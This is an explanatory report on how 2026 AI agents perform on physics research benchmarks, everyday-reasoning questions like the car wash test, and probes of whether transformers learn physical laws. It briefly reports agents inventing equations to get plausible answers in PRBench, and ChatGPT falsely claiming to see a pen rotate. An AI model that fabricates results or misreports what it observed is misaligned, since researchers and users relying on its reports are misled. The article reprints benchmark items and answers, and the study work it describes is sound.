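By October 2026 the best AI agents could solve nearly every research calculation that physicists set them, but they still failed most whole research projects. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 calculations in TheoPhysEval but passed only 23% of its attempts at the projects in FrontierPhysics. In both tests it ran in OpenAI's Codex at the highest reasoning effort.

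### Fifty unpublished calculations

TheoPhysEval began when Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave an AI model a problem he had solved but never published. According to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026), the model got it wrong but did better than he expected. Raju and a colleague then asked other physicists for similar problems.

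The 50 problems that Chandra and colleagues collected range from microbial ecology to string theory. Each had to relate to current research and have an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. The organisers also asked contributors not to publish their solutions soon, which excluded most results that the contributors cared about. The contributors instead submitted leftovers from research notes and variations on recent papers, in which known techniques extend a known result. The organisers asked for the hardest problems of this kind, but they did not reject problems that an AI could solve.

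Five agents attempted the whole set once with web search and once without. They could write and run programs both times, and most problems had an eight-hour limit.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's attempts with web search cost less than $3 per problem on average.

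Since each agent had only one run per track, small differences mean little. With web search, Astra solved every problem that Opus did, plus three more. If the two were equally good, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the same agent solved all three problems on which they differed.

Web search made little difference, even though many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature. The five agents together solved 177 of 250 with it and 174 without. One problem uses notation that a human could not follow without opening the paper it cites. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Some agents may have derived the formulas themselves, but that would not explain how they understood the notation. Knowing the formulas is not contamination, because the agents still had to work out the answers.

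### A problem about three holes

One of the problems needs no advanced physics. Two players hide in two of three holes, and neither knows where the other is. They take turns calling an air strike on any hole, including their own, which does them no harm. Both see where each strike lands, and the first to hit the other wins. The task is to work out how they should play and how often the player who starts wins.

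If the first player never strikes their own hole, half of their first strikes win. The other half land on the empty hole, and the second player, who knows that hole and their own, can then work out where the first player is. The first player therefore wins only half the time.

The first player does better to bluff sometimes by striking their own hole. The second player then cannot tell whether the hole just struck is empty or hides the first player. Suppose the second player replies by striking the third hole with probability z and the hole just struck with probability 1 − z.

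If the first player makes a real attempt, it wins at once half the time. Otherwise the first player has found the empty hole, knows where the opponent is, and wins next turn unless the reply hits the third hole. The chance of winning is

½ + ½(1 − z) = 1 − z/2

If the first player bluffs, a reply to the hole just struck loses them the game. A reply to the third hole lands on the empty one and gives the second player away, so the chance of winning is z. The second player does best by making the two choices equally good:

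1 − z/2 = z, so z = 2/3

Either way, the first player wins two thirds of games. A similar calculation gives the right amount of bluffing. If the first player bluffs with probability q, the second player wins with probability q by striking the hole just struck and (1 − q)/2 by striking the third hole. These probabilities are equal when q is 1/3, so the first player should pick one of the three holes at random. The second player gains nothing by bluffing, because a bluff can succeed only when the first player has also bluffed, and striking that hole would already have won.

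All five agents solved this problem on both tracks. It takes some thought, but the rules are complete and the question has one answer.

### What the agents got wrong

No agent solved the inverse problem, which shows a curve and asks for the equation that produced it. The prompt asks for an "autonomous differential equation" with at most five terms, round coefficients and no derivative above the first. The contributor's equation was

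f′(t) = D^(1/5) f(t) − 5 D^(1/3) f(t) + 500 f(t − 1) + 550

Here D^(1/5) and D^(1/3) are fractional derivatives, which generalise the ordinary derivative and depend on the curve's whole history. The next term depends on the curve's height one unit of time earlier. The curve's height is −1.1 before time zero, so the last two terms cancel for the first unit of time, because 500 × (−1.1) + 550 = 0.

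Few physicists would think of such terms on reading "differential equation". Chandra and colleagues accept that the problem may seem unfair but defend it because researchers sometimes have to relax their assumptions to make sense of imperfect data. They would have accepted any equation that fitted the curve well. In a separate chat, Astra did guess that the equation needed fractional derivatives and a delay, but it did not find the right numbers. The failure shows a limit in Astra's search for an unusual equation, but it is little evidence of whether Astra can do physics.

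Astra also failed three problems without web search that it solved with search, and it wrongly rejected two of them as impossible. On each of the three, it processed less than a fifth as many tokens as in its successful run. Reading web pages adds tokens, but a difference this large suggests that Astra stopped early in the failed runs.

Opus made a mistake that resembles a prior-driven error, except that the familiar version of the problem apparently came from a paper it had just read rather than from its training. The problem concerns heavy particles in a fluid stirred by two vortices that circle each other. In the prompt, the particles start at rest relative to the rotating vortices, and a link leads to a paper on a similar system. With web search, Opus used the paper's initial conditions instead of the prompt's, but without web search it used the right ones and solved the problem. Opus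 was run only once each way, so the difference could be due to chance.

The weaker agents made cruder substitutions. In the Page time problem about black holes, Gemini and GLM, with web search, used the published five-dimensional formulas without adapting them to four dimensions (three of space and one of time). This would be a serious mistake even in Newtonian gravity, where doubling the distance cuts the pull to a quarter in three dimensions of space but to an eighth in four. Without web search, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek all calculated the lengths of shortest curves where the problem needed the areas of smallest surfaces. In another problem, GLM wrongly declared, both with and without web search, that the question was equivalent to a different one.

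### Mistakes in the human solutions

Astra at first scored nearly 90%. The organisers showed it the human solutions to the problems it had failed and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the humans had made the mistakes, Kagan-Kans reports. The contributors checked and found subtle errors in their own work. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

The organisers looked for errors where Astra disagreed with the answer key, so they would have missed any error that Astra shared with a contributor. Ansari and colleagues' audit of older physics tests has the same weakness. Two prompts also left conventions unspecified, and the final grading accepts the different choices that the agents made. Neither point casts much doubt on the corrections, since they were made by the experts whose answers were wrong.

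Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin wrote one of the faulty solutions. He now has Astra check one of his old papers a day, and he told Kagan-Kans that it flags something in nearly all of them. This suggests that the faulty solutions were not unusually careless, although not every flag is necessarily a real error.

### Deriving results when the conditions change

*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test from October, marks each part of a theoretical argument instead of only the final answer. In 63 Reproduce problems, the model must derive published results from stated premises without seeing the paper. In 43 Discover problems, something in the published theory has been changed, and the model must work out which arguments still hold.

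One Discover problem concerns a matrix whose four characteristic roots form two pairs. A projector is a matrix that picks out the part of the system belonging to one pair. When all four roots merge, a number v goes to zero. The two projectors can be written as

E₊ = ½I + K/(2v) and E₋ = ½I − K/(2v)

where I is the identity matrix and K is a matrix that stays non-zero as v shrinks. Each projector therefore grows without limit, although their sum is always I. The published calculation covers two roots that merge on their own, so a solver who reuses it will miss this behaviour.

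GPT-5.6 Sol did best on both sets. On the Reproduce problems, it got 88% of the parts right but completed only 68% of the problems. A problem counts as complete only if every part is right. Most of these problems have four parts, and 0.88⁴ is about 60%, so this rule is enough to explain the gap.

On the Discover problems, Sol completed 74% without tools and 79% with symbolic computation and literature search. DeepSeek v4 Pro rose from 56% to 77%, but GLM-5.2 completed one problem fewer with tools. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the wrong parts by type, using only problems that a model had answered in both settings:

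| Main fault | Wrong parts without tools | Wrong parts with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 123 | 67 |
| Conceptual | 70 | 75 |
| Incomplete or unsupported | 74 | 50 |
| Derivation | 28 | 16 |

Calculation errors fell by almost half, but conceptual errors did not fall. This is expected, because a program checks the arithmetic but not the choice of equations. The two settings also gave the models different reasoning budgets, so the tools may not have caused all of the improvement.

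### Reproducing a published paper

Researchers at Peking University released PRBench, a set of 30 tasks, in March 2026. In each task, an agent receives a published physics paper and has to reproduce its numbers by writing the computer simulation itself, even though papers rarely describe every numerical choice.

The best agent, Codex running GPT-5.3, scored 34% overall, and no agent fully reproduced any paper's results. The agents could answer questions about the papers' methods, so their difficulty was in turning those methods into working programs.

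Some of the agents' errors were ordinary slips, such as wrong signs and indices, but others changed the physics of the problem. In one task, the protons and neutrons of a nucleus move in a field that they create. The program has to guess the field, calculate the motion, update the field, and repeat until the two agree. One agent instead fixed the field in advance and solved for a single particle, which is closer to a textbook exercise.

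In another task, on the theory of quarks, an agent replaced the paper's formulation with a more modern one, then read a symbol in the paper with its modern meaning instead of the paper's. Agents also tended to accept a result if the program ran without an error message. Some noticed a problem but, instead of fixing the faulty code, simplified the physics or made up equations to get a plausible answer.

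GPT-5.3 is much older than the models in TheoPhysEval, and newer ones may do far better. In October a physicist wrote that Claude Opus 5.5 had recreated the core of his doctoral thesis in ten hours, Kagan-Kans reports. That work had originally taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. This is a single success that he chose to publicise, so it can't replace a new PRBench score, but it suggests that the old score is a poor guide to current agents.

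### From a research question to a manuscript

A paper gives the agent a question and a rough method for answering it. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) withheld the papers. Its test, from November, has 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research. Each original project took at least two weeks, and the contributors reported an average of about 270 days.

The agent receives a brief like one a lab head might give a new colleague. It must read the literature, choose a method, do the work, and hand in numerical results and a manuscript. To pass, it must satisfy every numerical check and every criterion that the task's author marked as essential. A second AI agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, judges the manuscript and the record of the work.

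One task concerns a line of atoms driven by a laser. As the laser's frequency changes, the atoms switch from a disordered state to one in which excited and unexcited atoms alternate. The agent must find the frequency at which an infinitely long line would switch, but its simulated apparatus holds at most three atoms. The agent has to use the apparatus to build an accurate model, simulate longer lines with the model, and extrapolate to infinite length.

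The extrapolation leaves little room for error. At the transition, the strength of the alternating pattern falls with the length L of the line roughly as L^(−1/8), so doubling the length weakens it by only 8%. To compare two lengths, a physicist multiplies by a factor that cancels this decline and looks for the frequency at which the two curves cross. For lengths of 7 and 11, the simple rule makes the ratio of these factors

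(11/7)^(1/8) ≈ 1.058

But this line has ends, and they change the rule. The correct ratio is

[sin(π/9)/sin(π/13)]^(1/8) ≈ 1.046

The two differ by about 1%, which is enough to move the crossing. The brief does not include the second rule. The agent is supposed to realise that it needs this rule and find it in the literature.

Each of 22 models attempted every task three times, which makes 168 attempts per configuration.

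| Agent | Numerical checks passed | Whole task passed | Tasks passed at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% | 44.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.3% | 23.2% | 30.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3% | 19.6% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5% | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The gap between Opus and Astra is within the margin of error. The judge was a GPT model, so bias towards GPT models would not explain why Opus came first.

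When Astra failed a task once, it usually failed it on all three tries. If every attempt had an independent 23.2% chance of success, Astra would have passed about 55% of the tasks at least once, but it passed 30%.

Physicists read the records of all 168 attempts by Astra at its second-highest effort setting and labelled the 143 that had failed. An attempt could have several labels:

- insufficiently rigorous reasoning: 48%
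- poor physical intuition: 34%
- missing or misused literature: 27%
- instructions missed or misunderstood: 26%

In a typical lapse of rigour, the agent made a circular check, testing its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. Its usual failure of intuition was to overlook what mattered most in an experiment. In the task with the line of atoms, for instance, its list of error sources left out the decay of the excited atoms, which a specialist would have thought of at once.

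You et al. conclude that missing physics knowledge is not the main weakness. The examples support this, but the labels do not cleanly separate missing knowledge from other weaknesses, because a circular check fails to expose a wrong assumption, and that assumption is often about physics.

The reviewers also found nine failed attempts that should have passed. Passing them would have raised this configuration's score from 14.9% to 20.2%. After the reviewers changed some tasks and reran or regraded the affected attempts, the final score was 19.6%. Faulty marking therefore matters here, but far less than in the older tests.

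### Why Astra's two scores are so far apart

Part of the gap between 98% and 23% comes from differences in marking. Astra got all the numbers right in 66 of its 168 FrontierPhysics attempts but passed only 39, so 27 failed on the essential criteria alone. TheoPhysEval marks are based only on final answers, and by that standard Astra would score 39% on FrontierPhysics, which still leaves a gap of nearly 60 points that marking doesn't explain.

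Longer tasks offer more chances to fail. The task with the line of atoms checks at least five numbers, and an agent with an independent 83% chance of getting each one right would get all five right only 39% of the time. An early error can also carry over into later steps. TheoPhysEval includes four linked problems in which the agent writes a program to calculate how electrons behave in atoms and then in a crystal. GLM solved all four without web search, but when it had web search it made a sign error early on and failed all four.

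But length and coding cannot fully explain the strongest agents' errors. Astra and Opus both solved all four of those problems on both tracks, even though the finished program has to reproduce dozens of numbers to tight tolerances.

The information in the prompts may matter more. The electronic-structure prompts prescribe the method and nearly every setting, and they include warnings that certain natural ways of solving the equations give plausible but badly wrong results. FrontierPhysics forbids such help. Its reviewers checked that no brief contained knowledge that a competent researcher should already have or be able to find. An agent therefore has to notice possible errors itself, as with the ends of the line of atoms.

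This makes judgement the most likely source of much of the gap, but doesn't prove it, because the tests differ in other ways. Astra also solved the TheoPhysEval problems with very terse prompts. FrontierPhysics kept only 56 of 182 submissions, and You et al. warn that some task authors may design checks to keep pass rates low. A direct test would give agents the same FrontierPhysics task twice, once as written and once with the method spelled out.

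### What physicists think is still missing

Several leading theorists already use these systems. Edward Witten has credited Opus in recent papers, and Juan Maldacena uses OpenAI's models for calculations and literature searches. Karch keeps agents running almost around the clock on a free subscription from OpenAI, and Matthew Schwartz of Harvard uses them even more aggressively, according to Kagan-Kans.

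Yet Chandra and colleagues point out that autonomous agents have made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They think this is because a checkable calculation comes only late in research, after somebody has built a theory and chosen what to calculate with it. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher finds a simpler one that is still interesting. In their experience, current agents are poor at changing direction like this. When asked to suggest new problems, the agents also dwell on details that physicists find dull.

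The researchers describe these as impressions, and other physicists may have had different experiences. Physicists don't fully agree on what makes a problem interesting, so "taste" is hard to test. FrontierPhysics does not test it, because a physicist had already chosen each question.

The speed of improvement is the best evidence against a lasting limit. Raju's first trial failed around May 2026. In September he reported that leading models could solve about 60% of the TheoPhysEval problems, and a month later the figure was 98%. Scores on whole projects are rising too. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7% of its FrontierPhysics attempts, GPT-6 Sol 14% and GPT-6.1 Sol 20%. Those tasks require agents to choose methods and decide which effects matter, so at least this part of judgement is improving from one model to the next.

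Mathematics provides another reason for doubt. AI agents have solved important open mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, and some of the people who prompted them had no formal mathematical training. The agents can evidently find new methods. But mathematicians had stated those problems precisely long before, and a proof is enough to settle them. Many of the largest questions in physics have not yet been stated as precisely, and their answers must also agree with experiment.

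## Everyday objects and situations

Agents fail research projects partly because nobody tells them which effects matter. Models can fail for the same reason on questions that require no calculation, only a correct understanding of an ordinary situation. Researchers have tested one such question, about a car wash, far more thoroughly than the others.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question about a car wash spread on social media. Someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away asks, "Should I walk or drive?" They should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

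For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times on behalf of Opper, a company that sells access to many models. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, chose "drive" every time. Another 15 did so sometimes, and 33, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, never did.

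Nearly all the wrong answers gave the same reasons for walking: 50 metres is a short distance, and walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. Those are good reasons to walk for most errands. Some answers came close to identifying the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might have to go through an automatic wash, but still chose "walk". Claude Opus 4.5 suggested that the user "walk to the car wash, then drive your car through the wash", although the car would still be at home.

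A model could give the right answer without reasoning about the car. In a single trial before the ten runs, Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In each of the ten runs, it gave the same argument but answered "walk".

The models evidently have the knowledge that a car wash needs a car, since a small change to the prompt can produce the right answer. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tried several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 attempts each. The model never answered the bare question correctly. It was right in 30% of attempts when given facts about the user's car, including where it was parked, and in 85% when told to set out the situation and the task before answering. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that Sonnet 4.6 was right in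 all 100 attempts with this instruction alone. When the instruction was part of a longer prompt, the model was right in only 6 of 20 attempts with one such prompt and in none with another.

Neither experiment included a case where walking was the right answer. The instruction may have led the models to take the car into account, or it may just have made them more likely to answer "drive".

### Taking away the reason to drive

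Li and colleagues designed their tests to separate these two possibilities. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, they don't need to bring the car. A model that understood the original question should change its answer, while a model that always says "drive" will get the original question right and the gift card version wrong.

They first varied the distance, using seven open models whose probabilities they could read directly. Their score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "walk" to the probability of "drive", so zero means the two are equally likely and 2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as likely. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close.

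Distance should not affect the answer to the car wash question, so the score should stay below zero throughout. But in all seven models it fell as distance increased, much as it did for the coffee shop, though it started lower. Six of the models preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need for the car was only one influence on the answer, when it should have decided it.

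The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance, but apparently because it had only a weak preference for walking to begin with. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was 0.9, which makes "walk" about 2.5 times as likely. The car wash lowered its scores by about 2.5 on average, and

0.9 − 2.5 = −1.6

makes "drive" about five times as likely. Yet the same model had chosen "drive" only once in Wunderlich's ten runs. Li and colleagues measured the probabilities before the model could write any reasoning, so their curves may not describe how it answers when it has room to work.

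Their larger test, CORE-100, used ordinary written answers. It has 100 pairs of scenarios that differ in one fact, such as whether an object is a couch or a lamp, and the change reverses which action makes sense. Ten models answered each version seven times. Selectivity is the difference between two rates:

S = p(cautious option when it is needed) − p(cautious option when it is not)

The cautious option is the one the hidden condition would require, such as driving. A perfect solver scores 1, and one that always chooses driving scores 1 − 1 = 0.

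| | Cautious option when needed | Cautious option when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

In almost a fifth of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 acted on a condition that didn't apply. It never missed one that did, so it would have scored perfectly on a test made up only of questions like the original.

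New variants of the car wash question were still difficult for the models. When an object had to be at the destination, they chose the right action 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of hidden condition. GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive in only 46% of attempts on average. Two of the ten models made almost no mistakes of this kind.

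Li and colleagues also tried prompts similar to Jo's on four models, such as telling them to list the conditions for reaching the goal. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. This makes it more likely that part of Jo's improvement came about because the prompts made the models favour driving in general.

### Vegetables on an upturned plate

SimpleBench is an older and broader test of everyday judgement. Its creator, Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained, published a sample question in the Freethink article *No, LLMs still can’t reason like humans. This simple test reveals why*. In the question, one-armed Stephen puts a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a non-stick plate. He turns the plate upside down several times to look for marks on the other side, then counts only the vegetables that remain on top, "and strictly not any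 fruit". The options are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

The answer is 0, because everything has fallen off the plate. Stephen needs his only hand to hold the plate, so he can't hold the vegetables in place. Swinging the plate fast enough could keep them on, as it keeps water in a bucket whirled overhead, but people don't swing a plate to inspect it.

In 2024 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally answered 2 or 1. Philip attributes this to the wording, which he thinks led them to consider whether a tomato is a fruit, though that is irrelevant to the answer. He doesn't say how many times he asked, so the result for this question is anecdotal.

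The full benchmark has 213 questions with six options each, and each model answers every question five times, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. Most of the questions are private. The first four scores below come from a November 2025 copy of SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, and the last three come from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), which records the leaderboard on 8 September 2026.

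| Model | SimpleBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | 41.7% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

GPT-4o did hardly better than random guessing, which would score 16.7%. GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, which suggests that the decoys in the questions led it to wrong answers.

The human baseline is 83.7%, so the best models now score slightly higher than people. That comparison is rough, because the baseline comes from nine people who each answered 25 questions. With 225 answers in total, chance alone gives a margin of error of about

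2 × √(0.837 × 0.163/225) ≈ 0.05

or 5 percentage points, and differences between people widen it further. Fable 5.1 is within that margin. An earlier handful of people, whom Philip describes as more motivated and curious than average, had scored 92%. It is safer to conclude that the best models do about as well as ordinary people on this test, and perhaps not as well as careful ones.

### A pen held at one end

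The pen demonstrations are less systematic. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes how a YouTuber called FatherPhi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok what happens if you hold a pen horizontally with both hands and let go of one side. All three predicted that the free end would swing down. He then did it on live video, easily keeping the pen level with one hand, and asked ChatGPT what had happened. It replied, "I saw the pen rotate exactly as expected." The other two also struggled.

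A pen stays level because a grip can resist turning. Suppose the pen is 14 centimetres long and weighs 10 grams. The thumb presses down on the very end, and a finger supports the pen from below, 2 centimetres further in. The pen's weight acts at its middle, 5 centimetres beyond the finger. To balance it, the thumb must press with

5/2 = 2.5 times the pen's weight

or about the weight of 25 grams, which takes almost no effort. Without the thumb, the pen would tip off the finger. The chatbots' prediction would therefore be right for a rod that loses one of two simple supports, a common textbook problem. They may have answered that problem instead, but the videos can't confirm it.

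The chatbot's reply after the video is harder to excuse because the video showed the answer. ChatGPT may have failed to detect the pen's motion and answered from its own prediction instead. Science News says the chatbots did not have a vision problem, since they could identify the pen's colour and brand. But one still image is enough for that, whereas seeing whether the pen turned requires comparing several frames.

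These were single videos, without repeated attempts counted or a human comparison group. Science News pairs them with a more rigorous study from April 2026, in which AI agents worked on chemistry problems such as identifying the substances in a solution. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of 619 tasks, and used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26% of the time. The first figure may overstate how often they ignored evidence, because one lapse was enough for a task to count. If each task produced ten results, an agent that ignored one result in nine on average would still ignore at least one in roughly 68% of tasks. The study also did not cover reasoning models, so it gives only limited support to the idea that current models disregard what they see.

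### Whether the questions are unfair

One objection is that these are trick questions, which is what SimpleBench calls some of its own items. The car wash question is misleading because people rarely ask whether to walk or drive unless both are possible, so a helpful listener might assume that walking makes sense.

Wunderlich had a survey company put the question to 10,000 people, with the same two options, and 71.5% correctly chose "drive". Seven of the 53 models did better than that. Some participants were probably not paying attention, but this is unlikely to explain all the mistakes. If everyone who paid attention had answered correctly, 57% of the participants would have had to click at random to produce this result.

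The human raters in CORE-100 did much better, choosing the cautious option in 96.5% of the cases that called for it. But they were trained and paid, and Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which at least four out of five raters agreed. The true figure for attentive people on questions of this kind is probably between the two.

So the questions do mislead people, but in early 2026 they misled most models far more. A majority of people answered the car wash question correctly, while 33 models got it wrong all ten times. The charitable reading is also doubtful, because the models' explanations were about fuel and convenience and did not mention that the car might already be at the car wash.

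The objection applies more strongly to tests that select for failure. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 requests that cannot be carried out, such as lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, and added numbers that make each one look like a calculation problem. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. But the researchers kept versions that a strong model had failed and rewrote those it had solved, so the score is a poor guide to how often such mistakes happen in normal use.

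More usefully, they found that GLM-5.1 went ahead with the impossible task in 86% of the cases where it had recognised the trap. When asked only about the underlying fact, without the original task, models often gave the right answer. Having the relevant fact was not enough, just as in the wind problem, where DeepSeek copied down the latitude and then called it "not needed".

### Late-2026 models

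The ten models in CORE-100 date from July 2026 or earlier, so the results don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Correct answers to the original car wash question and Stephen's plate would mean less from these three models anyway, because both questions and their answers are now widely posted online.

Fresh questions are a better check. In November, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 elementary prompts in families of four, each with one question and three close variants. On single attempts, the top five of 18 models scored 96% to 98%. When the models had to be right consistently across a whole family, the scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest of these, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

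Some drop is inevitable, since a model with a 97% chance of getting each of four questions right, independently of the others, would get all four right only 89% of the time. The exam is also harder than a random sample of easy questions because the researchers chose starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In one question, the task is to look at a picture of several coffee mugs and count those in the foreground with no steam rising. More reasoning helped much less with such questions than with text, as it had with the drone and the boat. Only 16 of the 544 prompts test everyday physics, which is too few to tell whether the newest models still lose track of where the car is.

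## Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The best models now answer most everyday questions correctly, but a correct answer does not show what a model had to learn to produce it. Researchers can study this more easily by training a small model themselves on data generated from a law they already know. Planetary motion is a good test case because people could predict it before anyone knew the law of gravity.

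In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Anyone with enough past positions can fit the ellipse and continue it. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the Sun and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

Either approach will predict where the Earth will be next month. They come apart when the situation changes. If the Sun suddenly lost half its mass, the old ellipse would be useless, but Newton's law would still give an answer. A planet on a circular orbit around a mass M moves at v² = GM/r. To escape from a mass of M/2 it needs

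v² = 2G(M/2)/r = GM/r

which is the speed it already has. The Earth, whose orbit is nearly circular, would be on the verge of leaving for good.

### A transformer trained on planets

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits also learns the gravitational force. They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each, and wrote each system as a sequence of positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated each bin as a token. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next position. The training data contained no text.

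The model predicted orbits in new solar systems very well. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet doesn't move. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

To test whether the model had learned Newton's law, the researchers fine-tuned it to output forces instead of positions. They first used the eight planets of the solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. If the model already used something like the force, these few examples should have been enough, but its predictions for the other points were poor. A very simple method did well with the same examples. It was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and it averaged the forces at the two most similar known points.

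The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and looked for a formula that fitted its predictions. They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries many combinations of variables and operations and keeps a short one that fits well. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies:

| Sample | Formula recovered for the force |
|---|---|
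| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of the formulas resembles Newton's law, and three do not contain the distance. Those three have the form cos(cos …) or cos(sin …), which always lies between 0.54 and 1, so the strongest force they can give is less than twice the weakest. The simulated orbits ranged from 0.3 to 42 times the size of Earth's, which changes the true force by a factor of 140², or nearly 20,000.

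Vafa and colleagues go a little far in concluding that the model extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. All five samples were random draws from the predictions of one fine-tuned model, and a program that has to describe erratic numbers with a short formula may well return a different one each time. The table is better evidence that the predictions followed no simple law than that the model contained five laws. The program itself worked, since it found Newton's law in all five samples when the researchers applied it to predictions made from the true masses, positions and velocities.

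A more serious objection is that the model was not given the masses. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but a heavy planet and a light one follow the same orbit around a much heavier sun, so the planet's mass can't be worked out from the positions. The researchers partly allowed for this by supplying the force at two points of each test orbit. They also trained a second model on pairs of bodies with similar masses. In such a pair both bodies visibly move, the lighter one on the larger orbit, so a solver could in principle work out both masses from the positions. The formula recovered from this model, m₁/e^r, was still wrong.

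### The inductive bias probe

A model might fail to output forces only because forces are awkward to ask for. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to fill gaps in the data in one way instead of another. Someone who thinks in Newtonian terms will fill them using the state of the system, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

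The probe works as follows:

1. The researchers make 100 small datasets of 100 examples. In each dataset, the output is a different simple function of the state, such as a weighted sum of position and velocity.
2. They fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
3. Every copy makes predictions for the same set of new points.
4. For each pair of points, the researchers measure how much the predictions differ, averaged over the 100 copies.
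5. They repeat the process with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the results.

For two points xᵢ and xⱼ, the measure is

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −average of [m(xᵢ) − m(xⱼ)]²

where m(x) is one copy's prediction at x. Suppose three copies predict 2, 5 and 1 for one point and 2, 6 and 3 for another. The squared differences are 0, 1 and 4, so I is about −1.7. If the two points have almost the same state, a model that relies on the state should give a value near zero. The probe doesn't mark any prediction as right or wrong, because 100 examples leave many reasonable ways to fill the gaps.

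The orbit model did badly. It often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why. Models trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal next move, yet when the researchers fine-tuned one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The model had kept enough information to choose the next token, which was all that training rewarded. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and Ahn, 2025) makes a similar point about next-token training in general, which does not inherently reward a transformer for compressing what it has seen into a compact state.

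The probe shows what a model relies on when it has few examples, but determining whether the network lacks information about the state requires a different method.

### An older result: the mass on a spring

That method is to look inside the network. The best-known example in physics is now mainly of historical interest because its networks were tiny. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained 25 small transformers to predict the motion of a mass on a spring and found good evidence that the transformers used a known numerical method.

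The mass obeys

x″ + 2γx′ + ω²x = 0

where x is its position, ω sets how fast it oscillates and γ is the damping. Each transformer received a series of positions and velocities and had to predict the next pair. The researchers considered three methods that it might use. The one they favoured, the matrix exponential, multiplies the current position and velocity by a table of four numbers. Without damping, this gives

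new x = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt)

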